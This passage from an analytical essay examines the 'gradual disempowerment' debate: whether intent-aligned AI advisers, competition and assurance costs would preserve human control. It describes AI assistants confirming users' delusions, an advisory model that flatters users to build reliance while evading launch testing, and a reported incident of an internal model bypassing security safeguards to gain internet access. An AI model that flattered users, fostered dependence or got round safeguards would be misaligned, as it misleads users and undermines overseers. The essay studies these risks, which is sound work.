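People could still discover a flaw that a company's monitors miss if they asked an AI they trusted where things were heading. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used this idea to object to Kulveit and colleagues in the online discussion of their paper. He assumes that researchers have solved single-single alignment, so that a person can have, at little extra cost, a capable AI that really tries to do what she wants.

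Suppose a woman owns a shipping company, and her managers propose to let AI run it under rules that nobody could later change. She asks her own AI adviser how the plan would affect her. It tells her that within ten years she would own the company in name only, so she rejects the plan or demands a version in which she can replace the AI. Wanting to keep what she has is enough reason to do this, even if she doesn't care about the future of humanity.

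Greenblatt expects shareholders, directors and ministers to behave in much the same way. He finds it hard to believe that people with such advisers would never consult them. They wouldn't have to make every decision themselves. The owner could let AI set the prices and hire the crews, as long as she still decided what to do with the profits. If owners did lose control of a few organisations, everybody else could take those organisations to court, and they would probably hold only part of the world's resources.

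On this view, if all humans still lost power, some adviser must have lied to its principal or not really tried to help, which is ordinary misalignment. Davidson makes a similar assumption in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* when he expects powerful AI to help people understand a slow process while it is happening. Greenblatt admits that his argument isn't airtight.

An intent-aligned adviser can still be wrong. A participant who defended Kulveit's group pointed out that companies will build the AI that sells, which may be superhuman at many tasks but poor at foreseeing slow political change. Training can't easily teach that skill, because such forecasts take decades to check. People have already described the problem, which counts against the usual reply that people today have no hope of seeing it coming if AI of that quality can't. The owner's adviser could have read their paper, and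 would then only have to judge whether the warning applied to her company.

### People who would rather not know

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that good advice would help people much if they don't want it. His "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" holds that an AI built to satisfy people's preferences won't supply wisdom that those people lack. If they prefer not to hear bad news, the AI will follow that preference too.

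Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world. Byrnes thinks they would all have told him that price controls would hurt Venezuela, but Chávez didn't ask, didn't listen, or had other priorities. An AI economist probably wouldn't have had more influence on him. Religious fundamentalists would avoid an AI with a reputation for talking people out of their faith. Someone determined to believe something might watch two AI systems debate it and come away with better excuses for believing it.

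People can also ask the wrong question. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American rules kept many laboratories from testing for the virus. Byrnes imagines that the officials responsible had AI assistants. An assistant would have said no if asked whether forbidding testing was a good idea. But a junior official would have asked about the standard procedure, and a senior one would have asked how to avoid embarrassment. Both could have received excellent answers while the laboratories remained unable to test.

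The shipping owner might likewise ask her adviser how to beat last year's profits and tell it not to bother her with speculation about the 2040s. If she later loses the company, that doesn't prove the adviser ignored her preferences, just as a pension fund member's regret wouldn't prove that the AI had misunderstood the member. The owner wanted a quiet life and control of her company, and she couldn't fully have both.

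Her adviser could decide which of these wishes she acted on without telling a lie. She would probably approve the managers' plan if each report began with the profits, and refuse it if each began with the clause that nobody could change. Byrnes observes that when a choice has both good and bad consequences, people's preferences depend on which consequences they have in mind, so it may not be clear what following her preferences would mean.

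Developers could settle this as they might for the pension fund, by building an assistant that favours the wishes she would endorse after careful thought. It would raise the awkward clause even if she didn't want to hear about it. That might save her company, but the wisdom would come from the developers, and the assistant would be changing her mind on purpose. If they had favoured the wrong wishes, she might not be able to correct the assistant, because it would also be shaping the judgement she would use to do so. People who don't want such an assistant can also buy a different one.

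Byrnes wrote all this as a debate between his own optimistic and pessimistic sides, and he didn't declare a winner. The optimist replies that the developers' choice may not be so difficult in practice, and that the people who build the most powerful AI might be unusually wise.

### Values in conflict

Kulveit sees a deeper version of the same difficulty. He thinks a person's values are inconsistent, and that an AI which keeps refining them could end up with almost any values, including terrible ones. He recalls the blogger Scott Alexander, who feared that a clever moral philosopher could lead him by reasonable steps to the conclusion that seagulls ought to peck out his eyes, and who therefore refused to engage with such arguments. AI will probably be better at making them than any philosopher. Another participant suggested ordering the AI never to follow an argument to such a conclusion.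 That would rule out the seagulls but wouldn't help the shipping owner decide how much a quiet life is worth. Kulveit concedes that existing AI systems already work out people's values to some extent, with results that are sometimes surprisingly sane.

Kulveit also asks who would be consulting the adviser. He imagines a citizen whose AI politely confirms that the country is on its way to disempowerment and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The AI then says it can't help to destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and government-aligned overseers are watching it, and offers advice on mental health instead. This adviser is honest, but it isn't intent-aligned with the citizen alone, so Greenblatt could say that his argument doesn't cover it. Kulveit's point is that hardly anyone is trying to build an adviser that is intent-aligned with its user alone.

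Greenblatt's answer to most of this is that not everyone has to listen. He accepts that large groups of people may well fall for nonsense, some of it spread by others who want their power, but doubts that every powerful person would fail to ask for advice before their own organisation had deceived them. If one owner in a hundred took good advice, she would keep her ships, and at least one human would still have some power.

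Another participant roughly estimated that if only 1% of people listened properly, human control over the future might fall to about a hundredth of what it could have been. The loss would be huge, but it would happen only once, and those who had listened could help the others. I think this is a good reply to the claim that nobody would keep any power, though the other 99% could still lose theirs.

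### How people use assistants now

Huge numbers of people already consult AI about their lives, and *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked at what happens when they do. It studied 1.5 million conversations that ordinary customers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote it, and their two co-authors also helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

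They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her own values. Someone deciding whether to support a building project in a forest could be disempowered in any of these ways. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that doesn't reflect her own values. Or she might be too busy to write to the planners herself and send a letter the assistant wrote that misstates her view. Losing a skill or deferring to an expert doesn't count by itself.

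A transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 graded the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, the potential for false beliefs is mild if an assistant lets a mistaken statistic pass and severe if it confirms a delusion about a government plot. Opus also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted following the advice.

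The table gives shares of all the conversations. The last column includes some that Opus had graded only moderate.

| What the assistant might distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low, but on a service with 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have a severe potential to lead users to false beliefs. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

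The assistant agreed with what the user already believed more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. When some users described ordinary coincidences as evidence that people were stalking them, it answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others asked it to write their messages to a partner, sent each one word for word and came back for the next. Users usually asked for this kind of help and rarely objected to it.

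Sharma's group applied the same method to more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment rose over the year, sharply around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. Anthropic released new models shortly before the sharp rise, but the increase took months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the assistant. Or people may have rated fewer ordinary conversations as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of the sample.

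Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with at least a moderate potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. Where there were signs of actual harm, people who had acted on the advice or adopted its moral judgements, and showed signs of regret, gave lower ratings than average, while people who had come to believe something false gave higher ones. So users seem to notice bad advice when it ends in a quarrel with a girlfriend, but not when it leaves them with a false belief. Advice that slowly took away the shipping owner's influence would probably be of the second kind.

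This matters for training because companies often use people's choices between answers to build a *preference model*, which scores an assistant's answers as the assistant learns. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts, chosen to elicit disempowering replies. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and selected those that the preference model scored highest. This didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore didn't reliably discourage such replies, even though it had been trained on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

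The study's most important limit is that potential for disempowerment doesn't show that disempowerment happened. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions and explains her illness to her also has great potential to disempower her, but most doctors don't. The figures for actual harm don't solve this problem, because the study looks at each conversation separately. They would leave out a user who regretted a message a week later and told nobody, and they might include a user who only seemed to follow advice.

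The grades are also rough. Opus came within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts it as agreement when one grade is "moderate" and the other is "severe". Because only about one conversation in 1,300 is severe, a small number of wrong grades could change the rate considerably. The sample covers a single company's customers, and the people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

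### How an adviser could gain influence by talking

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what happens to someone who takes advice for years, which a single conversation can't show. Oberman gives the example of a driver who at first checks her navigation app's directions, finds that they are usually right, and stops checking. A year later, she can't reconstruct the route by herself. She still wants to go to the same places, but she has lost the habit of overruling the app.

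In the model, *ε* is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway, which Oberman calls her fallback. After each message, her reliance becomes

(1 − *δ*)*ε* + *η*(1 − *ε*).

Here *δ* is how fast reliance fades, and *η* is how strongly the message encourages reliance. *η* is zero for a plain answer and higher for a flattering one. Flattery has less effect on someone who already follows most of the advice.

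Oberman measures a person's power by how much she could guarantee herself even if the adviser gave the worst possible advice. Suppose that in each round she can do a hard task worth 1 to her or an easy one worth nothing. Without advice, she always does the hard one. If she follows advice in 30% of rounds, a hostile adviser could send her to the easy task in those rounds, so she can guarantee herself an average of only 0.7 per round, even though her own judgement is as good as before.

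His disempowerment index compares what a person could have achieved alone at the start with what they can expect now, and it has three parts. For example, the shipping owner could at first have secured 100 units of value without an adviser. She has since sold some ships on its advice and could now secure at most 80 alone, so changes to her situation have lost her 20. She has also come to follow advice so often that with a hostile adviser she could guarantee only 50, which adds a loss of 30. But her actual adviser is fairly decent, and with it she can expect 70, which offsets 20 of the loss. Her total loss is 20 + 30 − 20, or 30 units.

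If the adviser were perfectly faithful, the credit could equal or exceed the loss. She could then be better off than before but still unable to protect herself if the adviser changed. On Pettit's view, that inability would leave her unfree.

Oberman supposes that an adviser's reward is the user's approval, and that people who already defer to it second-guess its answers less and rate them higher. The adviser would then have a reason to encourage reliance. In his numerical example, a flattering message is slightly less useful than a plain answer and earns the adviser 0.1 fewer units of approval. It also raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before.

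In a session of 15 rounds, a flattering first message adds about 0.097 in approval over the remaining 14 rounds. This is less than the 0.1 the adviser gives up by sending it, so the adviser answers plainly throughout. In a session of 16 rounds, the added approval is about 0.102, so the adviser gains more than it loses by flattering. If the relationship had no end and reliance never faded, the best policy would be to flatter for 64 rounds, until the person followed about 47% of the advice, and then to answer plainly.

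The adviser's character is the same in both sessions, and only the length of the relationship differs. A test at launch would therefore find nothing wrong, because the adviser would not yet have begun to increase reliance. Oberman finds that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to flatter. A fixed limit on reliance, which the conversation can't change, restricts how much of Oberman's guarantee a person can lose through habit, but neither measure would bring back the owner's ships.

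The results depend on several assumptions. One is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done by herself, which is reasonable for a system that can write any text. Without this assumption, more influence might sometimes leave the adviser with less room to act. A less realistic assumption is that a person who doesn't obey a message acts as if she had never read it. A driver whose app suggests an odd turn may guess that there is a traffic jam ahead and choose a third route, and an owner who catches her adviser flattering her may stop trusting it. The model leaves out such reactions, which could protect people.

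It also leaves out that advice may change what a person wants and that her own skills may fade if she doesn't use them, both of which could make matters worse. The flattery result depends most on the assumption that reliance itself raises approval. Sharma and colleagues found high ratings that loosely fit this assumption, but they didn't follow anyone for long enough to test it.

### Is this evidence against Greenblatt?

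The adviser in Oberman's model pursues approval, while its owner wants good advice, so it is misaligned with her from the first message. When it increases her reliance on it without her agreement, it is also seeking power in a small way. Greenblatt can therefore accept the whole model as a description of what he hopes alignment research will prevent.

The real conversations are harder to classify. Suppose a man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him asks the assistant whether he is crazy. If he wants the truth, an assistant that agrees they are spying has failed him, and it isn't aligned in the sense that Greenblatt needs. If he wants somebody to agree with him, it has done what he wanted, and Byrnes is right about what such assistants will do. We can't tell from a thumbs-up which he wanted, and I suspect that most people who ask this question want both.

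I read the findings mainly as evidence that present assistants aren't the advisers Greenblatt has in mind, so the findings can't refute a claim about what would happen if people had such advisers. But they also suggest that people are less likely to get such advisers by default. If one company sold a faithful adviser and another sold a flattering one, many customers might prefer the flattering one, and the companies would learn this from customer ratings. Faithful advisers could therefore have few buyers even if alignment research succeeded completely.

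Rich and powerful people have better protection than the users in this study. The shipping owner could put the same question to AI systems from three different developers and pay somebody to look for disagreements. She also has a great deal to lose, which should make her more attentive, though it had little such effect on Chávez. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether people like her would ask, because their data leave out anyone who never asks. A more informative study would give some company directors an adviser that volunteers warnings about lost control, give others one that answers only what they ask, and check after a year which directors had switched their adviser off. Even directors who listened might be unable to act on the warning without losing ground to competitors who ignored it.

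## Could competition remove human control even if every AI were faithful?

Suppose the shipping owner's adviser explains the danger perfectly and she believes it. A rival line has just handed its business to AI under rules that nobody can change, and it now quotes prices in seconds, while her customers wait for her approval. She can refuse to do the same and perhaps lose her company to bankruptcy, or she can copy the rival and lose control of it that way. Competition might leave neither owner in charge even if both lines' AIs are *faithful*, meaning that each is intent-aligned with its own principal and tells that principal the truth.

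### The production web

Andrew Critch described this kind of trap in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, office software studies a company's cash flow and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do nearly their whole job, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Once the most automated companies also have factories that can make almost anything, they can trade in the kind of closed loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Critch calls the result a "production web".

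The web's workers leave with generous retirement packages. Its goods are so cheap that nobody can convince a court that consumers have been harmed. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or just appease them. By the time everyone is sure, the factories are too well defended to shut down, and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

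Critch tells several versions of the story, and they all end the same way. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up and governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones have to relax theirs or fall behind. Critch compares the process to a group of people walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and someone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still arrives. Aligning or shutting down one AI system or company would not stop the process, because another would take its place. So Critch wants research on making competition less fierce as well as on giving each system better goals.

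Critch wrote all the stories and assumed the same strong competition in each, so their shared ending doesn't show that the ending is hard to avoid. His critics dispute whether real competition would be that strong.

### Where would a faithful company spend its money?

The alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy replied that the AI systems in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary sense. Critch's companies aim roughly to maximise production, and Christiano asked why a company would have that aim if its AI were aligned with its shareholders. He granted that competition forces companies to automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of what they earn. But a faithful company can do all of this and still pay its shareholders when they want the money. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. Long before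 that, a faithful AI chief executive would tell the board where things were heading.

Critch answered with a story about those board meetings. At first the AI checks in regularly, and the board corrects it. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement to do so, and Critch hints that antitrust law is one reason.

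Critch thinks small departures from what the board wants can add up. 0.9999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 0.37, and after the million times he mentions, it is practically zero. This calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors along the way. A board that discovers its company has departed from its wishes can correct it, provided the company still obeys and competition allows enough time.

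Kosoy thought faithful AI could also help with the bargaining. Companies could ask it to design AI that cooperates, and even an uncooperative system would have reason to become cooperative if there was a small chance that its rivals would do the same. Carl Shulman added that an agreement would need very few parties. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China over $14 trillion. Such governments regulate companies for much weaker reasons than preventing their own extinction, and they have avoided destroying each other with nuclear weapons. He expected them to force a slowdown if their AI advisers told them the truth, and to be rich enough to afford it. He allowed that this could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers first.

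Critch doubted that the danger would ever look urgent enough for a summit. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a faction emerges that cares only about efficiency, and its companies give that culture an advantage. The other culture then tolerates a similar faction to keep up. Eventually the two factions cooperate with each other better than the two cultures do, and overwhelm both cultures.

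Christiano asked for an example of how that would work. American and Chinese manufacturers might make more goods if they shared their know-how, but a company that gave its knowledge away would do worse than one that sold it, so competition would eliminate the generous company. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. They could, but so could companies that answer to human shareholders, so such a deal gives the efficient factions no special advantage. This is the weakest part of Critch's case. He put the chance of human extinction through such a race this century at 10% or more, against about 3% for a takeover by a single power, but derived neither figure.

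### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano's confidence rests partly on an idea he set out in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. The second player therefore can't have a winning strategy, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself.

Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching one that gains them about as much influence. If an unaligned AI gets rich by building solar farms, people can have their own AI do the same. People who start with 90% of the world's resources would then keep about 90%, and could decide later how to use them.

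People also have to spend some of their income on living expenses, whereas an AI could reinvest everything it earned. In the exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated that if the world saved 99% of its income on average and he saved only 95%, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to saving, his share would fall by only about a third, so his estimate was too pessimistic. He pointed out that taxes and wars typically transfer far more than this.

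The best-known exception to this assumption is the alignment tax, the disadvantage of using aligned AI rather than unaligned AI. That exception disappears if faithful AI carries no such disadvantage, but others remain. For example, people who care little about the distant future will invest less in influencing it. Christiano regarded this as a one-time disadvantage. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on the post, objected that even a one-time loss could lose much of the future's potential value.

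Dai also saw a conflict between corrigibility and success. An AI that respects its user's wishes has to go along with her mistakes, and she may not understand a complicated strategy well enough to want it copied. Christiano replied that she could simply tell her AI to make money and to make sure that she stays in control of the company and its profits. Dai thought this instruction was much broader than the examples in Christiano's earlier writing, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. A broad instruction makes the AI more competitive, but it also makes the user depend on the AI's judgement in matters she can't follow.

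In the same discussion, Christiano conceded that he should have included an exception. People may give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time, even after researchers have learned to build aligned AI.

None of these remaining exceptions requires an AI to betray anybody. They come from people's impatience, confusion or carelessness, and some people are less prone to these faults than others. A patient and careful minority could still copy its rivals' strategies and keep its share, unless keeping control of its AIs puts it at a competitive disadvantage.

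### Paying once or paying for ever

David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in 2025 that competition could remove human control even if every AI were faithful. In the online discussion of the paper, he offered Ryan Greenblatt a simple model with two groups, A and B. Each consists of people and AI, and the people start in charge. The people in A ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in B ask the same of theirs, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. Whichever group has more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicts that A will survive but its people will no longer be in charge.

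The prediction follows almost directly from the rule that only the stronger group survives, because even the smallest handicap then eliminates a group. Greenblatt asked why both groups couldn't survive, and he changed the model. In his version, company A wants power to go to the AI systems descended from its own, while company B wants its own people to control as many resources as possible. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every starting point equally likely.

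If researchers have solved alignment, B's AI can gather power exactly as A's does. Its only extra tasks are to keep B's people alive and eventually let them decide how to use what it gathers. Greenblatt thinks both require very few resources, so even if the winner took everything, B would win almost half the time.

If researchers have not solved alignment, B stops for a month to work on it. B will still be ahead afterwards only if it started more than a month ahead, which happens in a third of cases. Greenblatt guesses that the month's work has a 50% chance of succeeding. So in one case in six, instead of one in two, B wins with AI that serves its people. He considers this a serious loss, but he blames it on B's failure to align its AI and on A's indifference to human control. He doesn't think "gradual disempowerment" describes it well.

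Greenblatt suspected that he and Krueger disagreed mainly about the alignment tax. He thought Krueger expected the tax to be permanent, while he himself thought a one-time tax would achieve a lot.

Over time the difference can become very large. In the invented example below, two groups start with equal resources, and one uses some of its resources to keep people in charge. The table shows that group's share of their combined resources.

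| What keeping people in charge costs | Share after 20 years | Share after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of resources once, then equal growth | 47% | 47% |
| A fixed yearly amount, 1% of starting resources, while both groups' investments double every year | 49% | 49% |
| Slower growth: 90% a year instead of 100% | 26% | 7% |
| Slower growth: 2.7% a year instead of 3% | 49% | 46% |

After a single loss of 10%, the human-led group has 90 units for every 100 that its rival has, and it keeps that ratio if both grow equally fast. If the human-led group instead grows by 90% a year while its rival grows by 100%, the ratio falls by 5% every year. A permanent cost can also be harmless if it doesn't grow with the economy. Greenblatt gives the example of feeding everybody, which he says now costs about 1% of the world's GDP and would cost a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant objected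 that people want to live much better than that, and that the transition might still be expensive.

The last row applies the same proportional handicap to an economy that grows at a more familiar rate, and after 50 years the handicap has had little effect. The damage therefore depends on how much the economy grows rather than on how many years pass.

As in Davidson's crowded market, people with a small share need not be poor. After 20 years of growing at 90% a year, the human-led group would have about 376,000 times what it started with. Its people would be disempowered in relative terms, but in absolute terms only if the stronger group used its advantage to take what they had. Krueger's rule that the weaker group dies assumes that the stronger group would do this.

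### What could make the cost permanent?

One possible reason competition could remove human control is that people make decisions slowly. Krueger thinks that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for the real one won't survive. The disadvantage would grow over time, since AI will get faster relative to people.

But people who are slow to make decisions can still own the results. Tom Davidson writes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that he could compete by letting his AI systems earn him as much money as possible without oversight. He therefore doubts that competition would push AI systems towards owning capital themselves. At worst, he imagines, the leaders could sit in a bunker while fierce economic and military competition unfolded above them, and later control whatever their AI had won. This works only if the AI hands over its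 winnings, and the leaders would have to judge correctly in advance that it would.

Krueger's stronger argument concerns *assurance*, the work of establishing that an AI can be trusted. He expects good assurance to require enormous resources even after researchers have solved alignment, because trusting even a perfectly aligned AI is irresponsible without strong evidence that it is aligned. He predicts that less careful competitors will decide their system seems aligned, release it and win.

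Checking that AI is faithful could slow a company down repeatedly, because every new generation has to be checked again. Suppose that two companies each need 26 weeks to produce a new generation, and that one of them spends two more weeks checking each. The careful company falls two weeks further behind with every generation, so after seven years it has finished 13 generations and its rival 14. A single six-week delay would have left it only six weeks behind.

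Checking AIs might also become easier. If people had good reason to trust one AI, it could check the next, and this work would speed up along with everything else. Similarly, Greenblatt hopes that a single extra month of safety work could produce AI systems that actively try to preserve human power and to align their successors better. He admits, though, that people in such a hurry would have to rely on some AI of dubious trustworthiness.

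People may never be able to verify some things, however much they spend. Two countries might be able to count each other's data centres, but it would be much harder for either to tell whether the other's leaders could still overrule their AI in practice or only on paper. Critch expects AI-run companies to agree easily on simple aims such as production but to fail to agree on complicated ones such as safeguarding human values. If he is right, countries could agree to limit computing power but not to keep people in charge.

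Verification matters because a permanent burden would put no one at a competitive disadvantage if everyone bore it. Davidson thinks the leaders of the main AI companies and countries could agree on this quite easily, since there are few of them and they face an *iterated prisoner's dilemma*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. When the same parties meet repeatedly, they can punish cheating, so cooperation can last.

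For example, suppose two companies each earn 10 a month if both keep people in charge, and 6 a month if neither does. A company that removes its people while the other keeps them earns 15 a month. If the rival notices after a month and does the same, the first company has gained 5 and then loses 4 every month, so cheating soon stops being worthwhile. If the rival takes a year to notice, the first company gains 60, which would take 15 months of punishment to cancel out. It may also grow too strong to punish during that year. Krueger's model is the extreme case, where a single week of cheating ends the game.

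Faithful AI might also bargain badly. In another of Critch's stories, two countries rely on automated systems to detect an attack and retaliate with everything they have, and one false alarm kills everybody. A participant in the discussion adapted this to AI that is mostly intent-aligned. The AI persuades each government, honestly but wrongly, that a hair-trigger threat is its best strategy. Shulman thought governments were unlikely to irreversibly hand their weapons to AI that predicted the result so poorly. His reply is stronger for AI with very broad abilities than for AI that is excellent at winning battles but mediocre at diplomacy.

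### Is a forced handover misalignment?

Suppose the shipping owner gives in to competition and tells her AI to run the company without consulting her. The AI warns her of the consequences, and she approves the change anyway. Five years later she has no real say over the ships. Each system did what its principal asked, so it is not obvious that any of them was misaligned.

Christiano considers an AI misaligned if it takes a person's property and doesn't return it when she asks, or if it keeps her happy with its decisions while drifting further and further from what she really wants. By this standard, the chief executive's situation in Critch's story about board meetings is a central example of misalignment. Critch preferred to call such a company "imperfectly aligned" because he treats alignment as a matter of degree.

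But her AI might offer to return the company at once and tell her, truthfully, that it will go bankrupt within a month if she insists on approving every quote. Better intent alignment would not help her then. She would need an agreement with the other shipping lines, or a law that binds them all. No AI in this case is misaligned with its principal, so the handover is misalignment only in the broader sense that Kulveit and colleagues use, in which an economy can be misaligned with the people who live in it. Critch made the same distinction when he described the production web as misaligned with human culture, even though each part was aligned well enough with the people who dealt with it that they let it continue.

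Competition would remove human control over faithful AIs only under rather special conditions. If faithful AI costs nothing extra and everyone knows that it is faithful, an AI-run shipping line that reports to its owner can be as fast as one that reports to nobody, so the owner doesn't have to choose between control and speed. Keeping control has to put her at a disadvantage, most likely because people can't be sure their AI is faithful. She could lose her business because she kept checking an AI that had been aligned all along, while a rival correctly guessed that its own AI was aligned and didn't check. People's inability to rule out misalignment would then have shaped the outcome, even though no AI was misaligned.

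### What AI companies did in 2026

AI companies faced a small version of this choice in 2026. In September, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed almost immediately that frontier AI development had to slow down. Elon Musk also supported the idea, but President Trump was sceptical.

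On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay and announced that Anthropic, too, was delaying work. It had postponed *pre-training*, the long and expensive first stage of building a model, from November to January at the earliest. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that he wanted stronger safeguards and better alignment first, and that no safety incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety-related work. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence, with limits that could rise as safety methods improved.

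These events give some support to the view that competitors can bear the disadvantage of slowing down. Two close rivals slowed down within three months of each other, and both acknowledged that they lost something by it. The loss was not trivial. According to *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, Amodei puts the usual gap between the leading American AI companies at only a few months. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay gives up half of it.

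Investors didn't punish Anthropic for the delay, at least at first. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after it had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market. But a broker recommended the shares that day and the company joined a major stock index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

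Much of the record also supports Krueger. Each company acted alone and for a limited time, and Anthropic continued its smaller research projects during the delay. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure that everyone complied, and OpenAI warned that without common rules the more careful companies would lose to those that ignored the risks. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also violate antitrust law, and OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. Critch had pointed to the same obstacle five years earlier.

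Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with both companies about slowing down. Nvidia sells the equipment that AI companies would buy less of if they did. The two companies that want limits also have no agreed way to measure what they would limit. OpenAI suggested a score for how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories calculate this score differently, so outsiders can't easily compare their results. This is a mild form of the verification problem, because text prediction is far easier to measure than human control.

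The pauses may also be weaker evidence of self-restraint than they seem. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down suits the laboratories, because each more capable model costs far more than the last and investors would like to see a profit. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of frightening people to get rules that would protect it from competitors. If either is right, the companies were partly acting in their own interest, and they might behave differently if restraint went against that interest.

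Amodei's proposals include a delay that recurs with each new frontier model. For 14 days after training one, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. UA.News reports that he wants the law to impose a longer wait, initially about 60 to 90 days, before companies may use a much more powerful model to improve its successors. A company that waited alone would fall a little further behind with each generation, as in the example of the two-week checks. If the law made every company wait, none would lose its place to a domestic rival, but foreign rivals could still gain on them.

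Some people in the industry might not want to sacrifice anything to keep humans in control. Lotz mentions that a colleague at Axios reported that some Anthropic employees have come to agree that humanity will safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Others strongly dispute this, and Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. If a company's leaders adopted the view that humanity will hand over authority, the company would resemble company A in Greenblatt's model, and its rivals could not count on its self-interest to make it cooperate.

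None of this tests what would happen if AI were faithful. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down because they were not satisfied that their systems were safe enough, which is closer to Greenblatt's second case, where B stops for a month to work on alignment. The pauses show that companies in that position will sometimes make a limited sacrifice. They are poor evidence of what competitors would do if they had to keep making sacrifices indefinitely, and both companies' appeals for common rules suggest that they doubt they could do that alone. There may be a slightly harder test in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work has not progressed enough by then.

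## Would control pass to a few people rather than to no one?

If a careful shipping owner loses her customers to a reckless rival whose AI is faithful to its owners, those owners collect the profits she used to make. Tom Davidson and Ryan Greenblatt expect the wider process to concentrate power in much the same way. As long as AI systems are intent-aligned with the people they work for, most of humanity may lose its influence, but the people who own the leading companies and run the leading states will keep theirs.

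Another critic in the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues thought that total disempowerment was unlikely as long as three features of today's world lasted, including limits on the rights of AI systems. A co-author of the paper replied that he could imagine serious disempowerment without any of the three failing completely, though he expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first. The critic then asked for a simple story, however exaggerated, in which every step was plausible and the last people starved while AI systems, rather than shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians, held power and colonised the stars. The critic couldn't think of one, and asked why no politician would win an election by promising to stop if the country were building gold statues to AI gods while people starved.

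### Where the wages would go

An economy's income goes partly to workers and partly to the owners of companies, land, machines and other assets. Kulveit's group conclude that people will lose economic influence when AI takes over the work and wages disappear. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson asks why the income would not go to the owners, who are also human. They wouldn't need to be good at business, because AI could invest the money for them.

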